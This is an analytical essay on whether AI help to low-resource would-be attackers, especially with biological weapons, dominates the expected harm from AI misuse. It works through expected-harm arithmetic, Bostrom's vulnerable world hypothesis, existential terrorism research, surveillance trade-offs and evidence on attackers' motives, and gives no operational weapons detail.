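# Many low-resource attackers and the expected harm from AI uplift

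## What the argument says

The argument from many low-resource attackers holds that the main danger of AI misuse comes from people who would like to kill on a large scale but have so far lacked the skill, rather than from governments or large terrorist organisations. A disturbed person with a gun can carry out a shooting but cannot cause an epidemic without expert help, because making a dangerous virus takes specialist knowledge and practical skill. An AI system that could stand in for the expert might remove that limit. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, describes this worry in *The Adolescence of Technology*. How much danger would follow, and how it would compare with the danger from everyone else who might misuse AI, depends on several separate factual questions.

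### Terms

Uplift is the increase in an attacker's chance of success, speed or scale that AI gives over what was available without it, so its size depends on the baseline. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) measures help to novices against unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. A new model can therefore show large uplift on this measure while adding little to the models already on the market. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines uplift as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, judged by speed, scale and depth. This definition works for past attacks, but the attacks that worry people most have not happened, so researchers can only test what AI enables someone to do.

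A low-resource actor is a person or small group with little money, training or organisation. A lone actor is one to five people acting without direction from an organisation or a state. The limit of five comes from *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti 2025), a report for the research institute GovAI that models attacks by "lone wolves". The two categories overlap but are not the same. Righetti divides lone actors into non-experts, who have at most an undergraduate degree and a basic set-up at home, and highly skilled individuals, who have doctorates in a relevant field and perhaps the use of a university laboratory. Both have a budget of between $10,000 and $1 million, so someone at the upper end can count as low-resource without being poor. Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher and chief suspect in the American anthrax letters of 2001, counts as a lone actor,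 but the argument is about people who lack his training and resources. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, does not count as a lone actor because more than five of its members worked on weapons.

Expected harm is the probability of each possible attack multiplied by the damage it would do, added up over all possible attacks. It is usually given as deaths per year. An attack that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in a given year and would kill a million people contributes 1,000 expected deaths a year, although in almost every year it will kill no one. The measure lets analysts weigh rare catastrophes against common small attacks, but any uncertainty about the probabilities and damage carries over into the result. Google DeepMind looks for scenarios in which its models could lead to "additional expected harm at a severe scale", and the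 *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* acknowledges that such estimates are highly uncertain because there is little history to draw on.

### The formula

For any one kind of attacker, expected harm is the product of four factors:

expected deaths per year = number of people able × attempt rate × chance of success × deaths per successful attack

The attempt rate is the share of people able to carry out an attack who try to do so in a given year. Righetti uses six parameters where this formula has four. The first three determine how many people are able to attack. They are the number of people with a given level of education, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, and the share who would be caught or stopped. The other three are the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and the deaths if it does.

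Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people could carry out a certain attack, one in a million of them tries each year, one attempt in a hundred succeeds, and each success kills 10,000 people. That averages one attempt a year and one success a century, or 100 expected deaths a year.

| Change to the example | Successful attacks, on average | Deaths in each | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
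| None | One in 100 years | 10,000 | 100 |
| Twice as many people able | One in 50 years | 10,000 | 200 |
| Twice the attempt rate | One in 50 years | 10,000 | 200 |
| Twice the chance of success | One in 50 years | 10,000 | 200 |
| Twice the deaths per attack | One in 100 years | 20,000 | 200 |

Doubling any factor doubles the total, and doubling all four multiplies it by sixteen. If AI made ten times as many people able to carry out an attack and changed nothing else, the total would be 1,000. But if the attempt rate is close to zero, the total stays close to zero, however many people are able to attack.

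The factors can change together. People who gain an ability through AI differ from those who spent years acquiring it, and they may be more or less inclined to use it. A better chance of success may also tempt people who would not otherwise have tried. In the scenario where AI coaches users through laboratory work and planning, Righetti doubles the attempt rate for people whose highest degree is a bachelor's in science or engineering but leaves it unchanged for biologists with doctorates.

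### Five premises

The full argument has five premises:

1. Some people want to cause mass harm.
2. Lack of ability is what stops most of them.
3. AI supplies the ability.
4. They would use it.
5. The resulting attacks make up most of the expected harm from AI misuse.

The argument requires that some people want to cause mass harm, and the main question about this opening premise is how many do. The answer depends on what "mass" means. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with AI laws, sets the threshold at 50 deaths from a single incident. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets it at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, and Righetti counts an outbreak as an epidemic only above 10,000 deaths. Someone with a grudge against a school or workplace may want to pass the lowest of these thresholds without any interest in reaching the highest.

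Even if many people want to carry out an attack, lack of ability may not be what stops them. They may fear arrest, recoil from the act or lose interest before their lack of skill matters, and in that case an AI tutor would not make an attack more likely. Righetti reports that the most common explanation for the absence of epidemic terrorism is that it is technically difficult and, partly for that reason, seldom attempted. That explanation supports the premise, but the record would look much the same if few people were willing to try.

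AI could also fail to supply what attackers lack. Advice does not provide materials or equipment, and it may convey little tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) explains that the company concentrates on chemical and biological weapons because knowledge can speed their development much more than that of nuclear or radiological weapons, where the bottleneck is access to materials. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* lists access to laboratories and sensitive materials among the physical barriers to biological weapons, but adds that these barriers are not absolute.

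"Supplies" is also a matter of degree. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create known threats. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. The formula's number of people able to create such threats would differ ten-thousandfold between those two readings.

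Someone who wants to carry out an attack, and has an AI system that could teach them the skills for a biological one, might still choose a gun. A shooting takes little preparation, whereas a biological attack could take months of work with no visible result. The expected harm from AI uplift therefore depends heavily on perseverance, meaning how long a would-be attacker keeps working before giving up or switching to something easier.

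Finally, low-resource actors could use AI to kill on a large scale and still account for a minor share of the harm, because AI also helps states, criminal organisations and well-funded terrorists. Righetti chose to study lone actors partly because they are among the least able today, so AI has the most room to improve their chances of success. But they start from such a low base that even a large improvement can leave the total harm they cause small. The GovAI model also excludes stronger actors, whose contribution is needed to work out the share of harm from low-resource ones. Righetti suggests treating the model's estimates as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI.

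A reader who thought each premise was 80% likely, given the ones before it, would think the whole argument was about 33% likely. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because concern about low-resource attackers can be justified without comparing them with other attackers. Anthropic treats the threat as a priority on the narrower grounds that people with modest resources sometimes attempt mass murder, that capable AI could raise novices to the level of experts, and that a biological attack could do so much damage that the expected harm is substantial even if attempts are few. All of that could be true even if states or organised groups are the larger danger.

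### Frequency, size and share

Writers on the subject often treat three separate claims as one: that attacks will become more frequent, that they will become larger, and that low-resource actors will account for most of the expected harm. Evidence for one claim may have no bearing on the others.

OpenAI's thresholds separate the frequency of attacks from their size. For models that help novices make known weapons, OpenAI describes the risk as a greater "likelihood and frequency" of attacks. Its higher threshold, "Critical", covers models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole engineering process without human intervention. For these models, OpenAI mentions millions of deaths. In the later document for regulators, OpenAI likewise lists lower barriers to entry and greater potential impact as alternative routes to the same category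 of risk.

The claim that attacks will become larger is ambiguous. A damage ceiling is the largest harm that a given kind of attacker could cause if everything went right. AI might raise the ceiling for the world's most skilled people by helping them make something worse than anyone can make now. Or it might spread existing skills, raising a novice's ceiling to the level that experts already had. Righetti draws this distinction and concentrates on the spread of existing skills. In the contrast between the gunman and the epidemic, too, the individual becomes far more dangerous, but the worst harm anyone could cause stays the same.

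Actors who carry out most attacks can still cause a minority of the harm. Analysts at CSIS, a Washington research institute, observe in *Adapting to the New Terrorism Landscape 25 Years After 9/11* that lone actors dominate terrorism in the United States today. Yet their attacks kill far fewer people than those of September 2001 did. In another invented example, low-resource actors carry out 50 attacks a year that kill four people each, and one organisation carries out one attack a decade that kills 10,000. The low-resource actors carry out 500 of the 501 attacks in a decade, but they account for 200 expected deaths a year against the organisation's 1,000. To cause as many deaths as the organisation, they would need to carry out five times as many attacks or kill five times as many people in each.

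One epidemic would have the same effect. If a low-resource actor caused an outbreak once a century that killed a million people, it would add 10,000 expected deaths a year, far more than everything else in the example. Harm of this sort is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large events account for most of the total. Counting attacks or averaging over past ones is therefore a poor way to tell who is responsible for most of the expected harm. The expected harm depends almost entirely on the probability of rare, extremely harmful attacks.

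### From Joy's essay to company policy

The idea is older than the AI systems to which people now apply it. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, which he co-founded, gave an early and influential version in Wired magazine. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) pointed out that the makers of twentieth-century weapons of mass destruction had needed rare materials, protected information or large-scale programmes. He expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to be different, because knowledge alone would be enough to use them, and called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Self-replication would make it worse, since an engineered organism can multiply, unlike a bomb, which explodes only once.

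Joy remarked in an aside that it was lucky that Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist. Kaczynski's bombs killed three people over 17 years. Joy's remark implies that an attacker's skills limit the damage more than the attacker's wishes do. Joy said less about how somebody without the training would get the knowledge, and the essay treats intelligent machines mainly as a danger in themselves. The idea that AI could teach unskilled people came later, and it explains how they might get that knowledge.

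Two years after Joy's essay, the Millennium Project, a futures research group, coined the term "single individual, massively destructive", or SIMAD, in a scenario called "The World Wakes Up". The group's *SIMAD and Lone Wolf Terrorism Prospects and Potential Strategies* applies the term to lone attackers who use or plan to use weapons of mass destruction. The British astronomer Martin Rees brought similar fears about small groups and single individuals to general readers in his 2003 book *Our Final Century*. Philippe van Nedervelde, a Belgian reserve officer with training in nuclear, biological and chemical defence, later used the term in Gizmodo's *Yes, One Person Could Actually Destroy the World*, saying that there was less to fear from a group such as al-Qaeda than from smart individuals with a violent grudge. He was describing gifted attackers with better tools, while the argument about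 AI uplift also covers attackers with no particular gifts.

By the end of the 2010s, the discussion had turned to what happens when such power is widespread. Phil Torres's *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn't Ready* (2019) borrowed the word "omniviolence" from the political scientist Daniel Deudney to describe a world in which a few people can kill enormous numbers of others. Around the same time, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined "easy nukes", a hugely destructive technology within anyone's reach.

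AI companies have since written versions of the idea into their safety policies. Anthropic issued its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, has a threshold for models that significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. A separate threshold covers well-resourced teams developing novel weapons. Google DeepMind's thresholds for the same kinds of weapons refer to low- to medium-resourced actors, with one level for "significant" harm and another for "severe" harm, according to a commentary on *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Policies like these commit the companies to taking AI-assisted novices seriously, but not to the view that novices are the largest part of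 the problem. By August 2026, according to the brokerage Webull's news feed, Anthropic was acting as though its models could already significantly help the people described in its lower threshold, but it had not concluded that they could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a novel weapon.

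## Easy nukes and the arithmetic of large populations

Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* bases its "easy nukes" thought experiment on a real event. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford had dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine", went for a walk in annoyance, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb based on that idea turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom supposes instead that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, arranged in the right way, had been enough.

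Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but to persuade other physicists not to publish, he would have had to tell them why. If a government had banned nuclear physics, the dismissed researchers would have wondered why, and scientists abroad would have made the discovery themselves. Confiscating the ingredients would also have failed, because metal is everywhere and broken glass would remain for decades. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists, people seeking revenge and people who were merely curious would then destroy many cities. In the optimistic version, the survivors abandon the cities, give up glass and electricity, and live under constant surveillance, and anyone found with the materials is executed on the spot. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

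Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody in 1933 knew how hard it would be to make a nuclear bomb, so it was luck that it turned out to be difficult. The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom regards this as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

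### Definitions

The hypothesis applies to a world in what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", which has three features:

1. Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch people and intervene reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to break the law, even in ways that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
2. Limited capacity for global governance. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems or protect global commons, particularly where vital national security interests are at stake.
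3. Diverse motivations. Among a large population of people and states with a recognizably human range of motives, many act largely out of self-interest, and some "would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves".

The people described in the last clause are called the apocalyptic residual. A Type-1 vulnerability exists when some technology is "so destructive and so easy to use" that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the actions of the apocalyptic residual "make civilizational devastation extremely likely". Civilizational devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (1.2 billion of the eight billion people alive) or a drop in global economic output of more than 50% lasting more than a decade.

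People belong to the residual because of what they would do, and they need not want civilization to end. An extortionist who blows up a city wants money. If hundreds of people with separate motives each destroy one city, civilization may collapse even though none of them intended it. Bostrom stresses that these people need not coordinate. The size of the residual therefore depends on the technology, because more people would use a weapon that destroys one city than one that kills everybody, including the user.

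### Destructiveness and ease

A Type-1 vulnerability requires both destructiveness and ease, and Bostrom varies his example to show how the two trade off. If anyone could make a portable thermonuclear weapon at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, civilization would clearly be vulnerable. If a small nuclear bomb took five semi-skilled people a year to make, most cities would probably survive, although well-resourced terrorist groups would become much more dangerous. But if the same effort could produce a biological agent able to kill billions after a single release, civilization would probably fall within a few years, because only one team would have to succeed.

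The trade-off can be put in numbers by dividing 1.2 billion deaths by the deaths in each attack:

| Deaths in each attack | Attacks needed to kill 1.2 billion people |
|---|---|
| 10 | 120 million |
| 1 million | 1,200 |
| 100 million | 12 |
| 1.2 billion | 1 |

Guns are easy to use, and in many countries easy to get, but if each shooting killed ten people, no plausible number of attackers would reach the threshold. Cyberattacks are similar. Bostrom notes that hackers have disabled city services for ransom, and that their motives resemble those of the people who would use easy nukes, but the damage is far smaller.

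Real nuclear weapons are destructive but hard to build. Nine states have them, and as far as anyone knows, no non-state group ever has. If only one in a million actors able to launch a nuclear war would choose to, a handful of them would be little cause for alarm. The danger from states arises when ordinary leaders have strong incentives to attack, for example because the side that strikes first will survive. Bostrom puts that danger in a separate category, Type-2a, and it would remain even if no one belonged to the apocalyptic residual.

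The threshold for devastation is far above the harm considered in most discussions of AI misuse. An AI-assisted attack that killed 10,000 people would be one of the worst crimes in history, yet it would take 120,000 such attacks to kill 1.2 billion people. The argument about low-resource attackers can therefore be right even if no Type-1 vulnerability exists, because it relies on Bostrom's reasoning about large numbers, which applies at any scale of harm.

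### The chance of at least one attack

Suppose that N people are able to carry out an attack, and that each has the same small probability p of trying in a given year, whatever the others do. Each person refrains with probability 1 − p, so all of them refrain with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The chance that at least one person tries is what remains:

chance of at least one attempt = 1 − (1 − p)^N

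When p is tiny, 1 − p is almost exactly e^(−p), where e is the constant 2.718. The formula then simplifies to:

chance of at least one attempt ≈ 1 − e^(−Np)

The expected number of attempts in a year is Np, and the chance of at least one attempt depends only on that number. A million people with a one-in-ten-million chance each are as dangerous as ten million people with a one-in-a-hundred-million chance each.

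For the million people, the expected number of attempts is 0.1 a year, and the chance of at least one in a given year is 9.5%. Over ten years, the expected number is 1 and the chance of at least one is 63%. That chance is below 100% because some decades would have more than one attempt and others none.

| Expected number of attempts | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% |
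| 1 | 63% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 10 | 99.995% |

Many informal statements of the argument rest on this calculation. Martin Rees wrote of "millions of independent fingers on the button" of a doomsday machine. Amodei, in a passage quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, fears that if many malicious people had an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it". *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) applies similar reasoning to how long civilizations last, on Earth or elsewhere, once biotechnology gives thousands or millions of individuals the power to end them.

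A large population makes an attack likely only if p, each person's chance of trying in a given year, is at least comparable to 1/N, where N is the number of people able to attack. If all eight billion people could attack and each had a one-in-a-trillion chance of trying in a given year, the expected number of attempts would be 0.008 and the chance of seeing one would be under 1%. Bostrom writes that the conclusion "almost follows from the law of large numbers", given a "small but appreciable chance" that any randomly selected person would want to cause such destruction. The conclusion therefore depends on how large that chance is. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an undeterrable residual, which would be more than 8,000 people worldwide, but offers no data for the figure. The figure is also a share of the population, not a yearly rate, and someone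 could belong to the residual for decades without ever acting.

*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a critical essay, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. The argument is consistent with this, since a small share of a very large population can still be thousands of people. The objection succeeds only if the share is so small that the expected number of attempts stays well below one.

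The formula counts attempts, and most attempts at anything difficult fail. The million people in the example are expected to make one attempt in a decade. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the expected number of successes is 0.01, and the chance of at least one successful attack is about 1%, compared with 63% if every attempt succeeded. An AI system that raised the success rate from one in a hundred to one in ten would raise that chance from about 1% to 9.5% without changing anybody's motives.

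The chance of an attempt also depends on the length of the period. Over a century, the same million people would almost certainly make at least one attempt. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) argues that using cumulative risk instead of the risk in a single period inflates estimates of the value of reducing the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse. In the example, the chance of at least one attempt over ten years is 63%, but a measure that removed all the danger for one year would lower it only to 59%.

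### Uncertainty about the attempt rate

Nobody knows p. Suppose it is equally likely to be one in ten million or one in ten billion, and that a million people can attack. The ten-year chance of an attempt is 63% if the higher figure is right and 0.1% if the lower one is. The overall chance is the average of the two, about 32%.

Almost all of that 32% comes from the higher rate. Replacing one in ten billion with zero would lower the answer by a twentieth of a percentage point. If a million people are able to make an attempt, someone who gives even odds to the higher rate and to would-be attackers being extremely rare should still put the chance of an attempt in the next decade at nearly one in three.

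Picking a middle value for p gives the wrong ten-year chance. The geometric mean, the natural midpoint between two rates a thousandfold apart, is about one in 316 million, which gives a chance of only 3%. The ordinary average is about one in 20 million, which gives 39%. That is too high because it treats the expected attempts as evenly divided between the two possibilities, when they are concentrated in the one where p is high. The ordinary average does give the right expected harm, since expected deaths rise in proportion to p.

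Years without an attack are evidence for the lower rate. If a million people had been able to attack for ten years and none had tried, the probability of the higher rate would fall from 50% to 27%, and the chance of an attempt in the next ten years would fall from 32% to 17%. After a second decade without an attempt, that chance would fall to 8%. But this applies only to years in which the million people were able to attack. If almost nobody had the skill, even a century without an attack is weak evidence about what they would have done with it.

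### When people do not act independently

The formula assumes that people decide independently, but not that they are all equally likely to attack. If their probabilities differ, Np is the sum of the individual probabilities. Bostrom remarks in a note that as the number of independent actors increases, the probability that at least one of them acts tends to one. This is true if each added actor has at least some minimum probability of acting. But if each new group is much less likely to attack than the last, the sum can level off, and the probability of an attack can then level off below one.

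Imitation breaks the assumption. Bostrom expects that after one nuclear attack by an individual, everyone would know that such a thing was possible, and more people would consider it. If imitators add to the attacks that would have happened anyway, the chance of a first attack stays the same and the expected total rises. Suppose instead that the million people still average one attempt a decade, but attempts come only in clusters of ten. A cluster then arrives once a century on average. The chance of any attempt in a given decade falls from 63% to 9.5%, but a decade with any attempts has at least ten. Expected harm is unchanged if each attack does the same damage, but emergency services would find a cluster much harder to handle.

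Potential attackers may also depend on the same source of ability. If a million people could attack only with the help of one AI model, and its safeguards had a 10% chance of failing during the decade, the ten-year chance of an attempt would be 10% of 63%, or about 6%. Even with a billion users, it could not exceed 10%, because there would be a 90% chance that the safeguards held and nobody could attack.

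Attacks that need several people require a different calculation, because members of a group recruit one another and share beliefs. The number of dangerous groups therefore depends on what brings willing people together. If groups formed at random and one person in a million were willing, the chance that all five members of a group were willing would be one in 10^30.

### What existential terrorism would require

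This difference between individuals and groups is central to *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023), which uses the term for violence by non-state actors, including individuals, that might cause human extinction or a global collapse of civilization. Kallenborn and Ackerman, who are terrorism researchers, agree with Bostrom about motives. They consider it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people will decide to exterminate humanity, whether from despair, delusion or a private system of belief.

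Those people would still need a way to do it, and Kallenborn and Ackerman think this is currently much harder for an individual than for a group. A group generally needs a shared ideology, and few ideologies call for the end of the world. The two identify three candidates: the belief that a corrupt world must perish so that a better one can replace it, extreme forms of environmentalism, and a version of utilitarianism in which ending all life is the surest way to end suffering. No violent group has yet explicitly adopted the last.

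Their analysis separates three ways a non-state actor could cause such harm. The first is a direct or indirect attack on humanity. They think weapons based on biotechnology are the only existing ones even plausibly within reach of terrorists acting on their own, because organisms reproduce and contagious ones spread themselves. Terrorists could not plausibly collect enough nuclear weapons, so they would have to provoke states into using theirs. The second is sabotaging efforts to prevent a catastrophe already on its way, such as a mission to deflect an asteroid. The third is systemic harm, in which an attack with more ordinary aims makes the world less safe, for instance by leading governments to neglect other dangers or to overreact.

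Kallenborn and Ackerman rate each route to existential terrorism by the motivation and capability it requires and by how much it depends on circumstances. Routes that require less capability tend to depend more on circumstances. Sabotaging an asteroid mission might take little skill, but it would matter only if a large asteroid were approaching and nobody could launch a replacement in time. An engineered pandemic would depend much less on timing, but it would take scientific expertise and resources far beyond those of a typical terrorist organisation, even one with a state sponsor. They conclude that existential terrorism is extremely unlikely in the near to medium term, but they name AI among the advances that might lower the barriers considerably.

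That conclusion applies to attacks that destroy civilization. An attack a thousand times less deadly could still kill more than a million people, and it might require much less capability.

### Whether technology is moving this way

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that individuals are becoming more dangerous. In a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he says he has never seen a data series that shows small groups doing more and more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes. He quotes Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could have 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, who plotted an index of weapons' lethality in 2018 and found that it rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the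 heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

One reader answered that a thief does not pay what a weapon cost to develop. A more general answer is that Bostrom's hypothesis is about a sudden discovery, and no one could have predicted Hiroshima from the record of explosives before 1945. A flat trend is thus weak evidence against a future black ball. It is better evidence against the claim that a steady spread of technology has already been making individuals more lethal, and people who say that AI is doing so now need to answer Hanson with data.

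Hanson also worries that planning around extreme and unlikely scenarios may lead to poor policy ("bad cases make bad law"), particularly when equally extreme scenarios, such as a global tyranny, support the opposite policy.

A different objection concerns who counts toward N. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics by 2100 at one in 30. He has argued that as biotechnology spreads, the pool of people that might include someone with "omnicidal tendencies" grows thousands or millions of times larger. Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, replies that a larger pool does not show that anyone in it will gain the means to cause such a catastrophe. In the formula, N includes only people who can carry out the whole attack, so a million new users of gene-editing kits would not increase N if none of them could do so.

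Thorstad also disputes Ord's best example of the motive, denying that Aum Shinrikyo sought to destroy humanity. Kallenborn and Ackerman list the cult among groups that wanted to destroy civilization, citing its leader's hope of starting an apocalyptic war and emerging from it as a new Christ. The disagreement is partly about words, since someone who plans to rule the survivors does not want everyone dead. The disagreement matters less for smaller attacks, for which an intent to kill is a sufficient motive.

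### Friendly and vulnerable worlds

Michael Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) proposes a rival view, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that technology is extremely unlikely ever to make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if governance stays as weak as it is now. A continuum of views lies between the two. Nielsen thinks most people assume the friendly view without a good argument for it. He traces the disagreement to whether "recipes for ruin" are possible, meaning cheap, simple instructions for something catastrophic that governments could hardly control.

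Common sense is a poor guide to whether easy nuclear weapons are possible. Admiral William Leahy, a senior American commander who had taught physics and chemistry, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen calculates that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost roughly $50,000 if bought as electricity. The energy therefore doesn't explain why nuclear weapons are expensive, and it doesn't rule out a cheaper way to make them.

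Nielsen thinks the absence of accidental ruin so far, which some people cite as evidence that ruin is hard to cause, shows only that it is hard to cause by accident. Natural processes are undirected and have produced only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas someone who understands the science can narrow the search. If AI improves that understanding, it would help people with good and bad intentions alike search faster.

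Nielsen's most useful qualification is that a technology's destructiveness depends on the conditions in which it is used. Fire is far less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant buildings and a fire brigade, and whether a germ causes a pandemic depends on the immunity of the people exposed to it. A successful attack can therefore kill fewer people over time, even as more people become able to carry one out. This dependence on conditions also makes the vulnerable world hypothesis hard to test, because the hypothesis covers every combination of technologies and defences that might ever exist. Nielsen concludes that people can judge it more or less plausible but cannot test it in the usual sense.

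### Shrinking the residual

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that Bostrom says little about who belongs to the apocalyptic residual and why. Its membership changes, and policy might reduce it. Ćirković suggests that totalitarian regimes and ideologies produce a significant share of these people. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death. The remedy would be to resist totalitarianism and deradicalize those it has damaged. Ćirković also proposes mapping possible technologies in advance, so that researchers can recognise black balls and avoid developing them.

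A novel is weak evidence about the causes of mass violence, and Ćirković calls for research to fill the gap. Bostrom is pessimistic for a separate reason, which is that halving the residual would probably cut Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%. The number of attackers a given black ball would require is unknown and could be anything from one to many thousands. Halving the residual prevents devastation only if that number is between half the residual's present size and its full present size. If the number is equally likely to fall anywhere in a ten-thousandfold range on a logarithmic scale, the chance of that is about 7.5%.

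Halving the residual helps more against attacks that fall short of devastation, because expected deaths fall in proportion to the attempt rate. In the example of a million able people, halving the attempt rate lowers the ten-year chance of an attempt from 63% to 39%. Ćirković's proposal would therefore help more against attacks that kill thousands than against a weapon that any one person could use to end civilization.

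### Surveillance

The most controversial part of Bostrom's paper is about how to survive a Type-1 vulnerability. Deterrence fails against people who do not care what happens to them, so states would have to intercept anyone who began preparing an attack. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software analyzes the recordings, and officers step in when it detects something suspicious. This would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world economic output.

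Readers disagree about whether Bostrom is recommending mass surveillance. In the online discussion of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a critical essay, one of his defenders points out that he says it would be necessary only if a technology existed with which a single malicious act could kill billions. Tabarrok finds Bostrom's paper unclear on this, because its opening summary of policy implications says that a general defence against black balls would need worldwide surveillance in real time. Bostrom acknowledges that such a system could entrench despots, and declines to say whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. The conditional claim is also questionable, since good enough vaccines or protective equipment might stop an engineered pandemic without mass surveillance.

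Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which surveillance slides into totalitarianism, totalitarianism radicalizes more people, and the added radicals seem to justify more surveillance. Nielsen is also wary, but asks whether engineers and lawmakers could design a system with strong guarantees that it would protect existing liberties while detecting catastrophic threats.

Large populations also make dangerous people hard to find. Suppose that one person in a million is dangerous, or 8,000 people worldwide, and that a monitoring system identifies all of them but wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. It would flag eight million innocent people, a thousand for every real threat. Bostrom suggests that after the loss of a few great cities, the public might accept locking up a hundred innocent people for each genuine plotter. Even that ratio would require a system that wrongly flagged no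 more than one innocent person in 10,000.

Limiting what people can do avoids this problem, because nobody has to work out who is dangerous. Bostrom proposes, for example, that a few closely monitored companies should make DNA to order, so that the public does not own the machines. Such measures reduce N whatever the value of p. They would not stop a weapon made of glass, metal and a battery, and Bostrom warns that the protection might be temporary. But biological weapons still depend on materials and equipment that governments can restrict.

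## How many people have the will to kill on a large scale

In January 2026 Amodei argued that the people to whom AI would give the ability to kill on a large scale are more likely to want to use it than those who already have it.

### Ability and motive

Mass killing takes both motive and ability, and Amodei suspects that people who have one are less likely than average to have the other. Anyone able to release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a stable, disciplined personality. Such a person has a lot to lose, and would want to kill huge numbers of strangers only out of malice, intense grievance or mental instability. A disturbed loner who wants to kill rarely has the discipline or the skill. A capable enough AI system would break this correlation by guiding the loner through the work over weeks or months, much as technical support staff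 help someone fix a computer.

For example, in a hypothetical country of 100 million people, 100,000 have the skill to cause an epidemic, and one in 100,000 of them is willing to do it. Among everyone else, one in 10,000 is willing. AI then gives the skill to a tenth of the unskilled, regardless of their motives.

| | Willing, before AI | Unwilling, before AI | Willing, after AI | Unwilling, after AI |
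|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 1 | 99,999 | 1,000 | 10,089,000 |
| Unskilled | 9,990 | 99,890,010 | 8,991 | 89,901,009 |

The number of skilled people has grown about a hundredfold, but the number who are both skilled and willing to kill on a large scale has grown a thousandfold, even though nobody's motives have changed. This is because the newly skilled are ten times as likely to be willing as those who already had the skills.

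The correlation affects how much danger AI adds, but AI adds some whether or not the correlation holds. If unskilled people were as willing as skilled ones, the number who are both skilled and willing would still grow from 1 to about 101. If they were a tenth as willing, it would grow to about 11.

### Evidence from skilled attackers

Amodei names Ivins and Kaczynski as exceptions who became huge stories because people like them are so rare. Both had doctorates, but only Ivins's training was useful for the attacks. Kaczynski's mathematics did not help him make bombs, so his case is better evidence that a killer can be patient and intelligent than that specialists turn to murder. Ivins does not seem to have wanted to kill as many people as possible. His suspected motive was to win political support for continuing his anthrax vaccine research.

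Two cases alone cannot show whether skilled people are less willing than others, because the rate also depends on how many skilled people there are. Righetti estimates that about 150,000 people worldwide have a doctorate in laboratory biology and enough money to attempt an attack. One attacker like Ivins among them in 30 years would be a rate of about 0.2 per million people per year. The United States had 158 public mass shootings between 1976 and 2018, or about 0.015 per million adults per year. By this crude comparison, biologists look more dangerous than the average adult, but the result depends on a single man who came to attention because of the attack.

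Research on the education of terrorists covers many more people. Alan Krueger and Jitka Malečková found in *Education, Poverty and Terrorism* (2003) that Hezbollah fighters who had died in action were somewhat better educated and less likely to be poor than the Lebanese population. In *Engineers of Jihad* (2016), Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog found that nearly half of the university-educated Islamist militants whose subject they could establish had studied engineering, a far higher share than among students overall.

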